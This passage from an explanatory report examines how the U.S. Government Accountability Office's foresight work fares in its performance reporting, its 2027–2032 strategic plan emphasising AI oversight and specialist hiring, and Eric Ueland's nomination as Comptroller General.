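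GAO's performance documents contain little information about how the Center is doing. GAO's annual performance report for fiscal year 2025 compared the agency's results with the targets in its performance plan. None of the 13 agency-wide measures in the table on GAO's *Performance* page concerns foresight. They include financial benefits ($62.5 billion in fiscal 2026), the share of past recommendations that agencies and Congress have carried out (78 percent), and staff retention.

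One of the measures is relevant to Sanford's argument that foresight helps GAO hire the right people in time. GAO's new hire rate, the number of people it hired as a percentage of the number it planned to hire, fell from 89 percent in fiscal 2025 to 64 percent in 2026, against a target of 80 percent. Knowing which experts Congress will need is less useful when GAO cannot hire as many people as it planned.

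#### The 2027–2032 plan

GAO issued its next strategic plan on October 15, 2026, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. In its short summary of the plan, GAO lists the rise of AI first among the challenges facing Congress, ahead of fiscal pressures and national security threats. AI was much less prominent in 2022, when it had no trend paper of its own, although Sanford discussed it under the trend on health technologies. This is a second case, after pandemics, of GAO giving a subject the most prominent place only once it was already dominating the news.

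Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, reported the plan's main commitments on technology. GAO wants to help Congress "anticipate emerging science and technology trends, opportunities, and risks, including artificial intelligence." It intends to:

- study how agencies use and oversee AI, and whether AI policies and regulations work
- examine the national security implications, including hostile uses of AI, autonomous systems, and the reliability of decisions that people make with AI's help
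- explain the policy implications of new technologies through technology assessments
- streamline its hiring of specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity, and train its existing staff

The plan thus keeps the idea of anticipating what Congress will need, but technology assessments are STAA's main product, not the Center's. Neither Will's article nor GAO's summary mentions the Center, its fellows or any trend papers. Both are brief, so the omission does not prove that GAO left the fellows out. Sanford was still speaking for the plan in November 2026, when he said in Federal News Network's *A new GAO strategic plan looks at the capabilities Congress will need* (2026) that his office had put "a big emphasis on being clear and concise."

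GAO published a separate volume of trends with each of its two previous plans, and it publicly acknowledged the fellows' help in the 2022 volume. Its public statements about the new plan don't make clear whether it folded the trends into the main plan to keep it short or dropped them. The fellows may be doing the same work with less public credit if GAO folded the trends in, but the Center has lost its most visible product if GAO dropped them.

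GAO may soon have a permanent head again. On November 16, 2026, the White House nominated Eric Ueland for a 15-year term as Comptroller General, according to *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* (Bracken, 2026). Ueland is a longtime Republican Senate staffer and the deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. His confirmation would put a senior White House budget official in charge of an agency that works for Congress, as *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) also noted.

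According to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026), a Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by December 1. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was blocking it from a group vote with other nominees, so the Senate would have to vote on Ueland separately. Ueland is not known to have said anything about the Center. OMB guidance from 2020 or earlier recommended that federal agencies use strategic foresight to prepare for threats and opportunities, but it reveals little about his own priorities.
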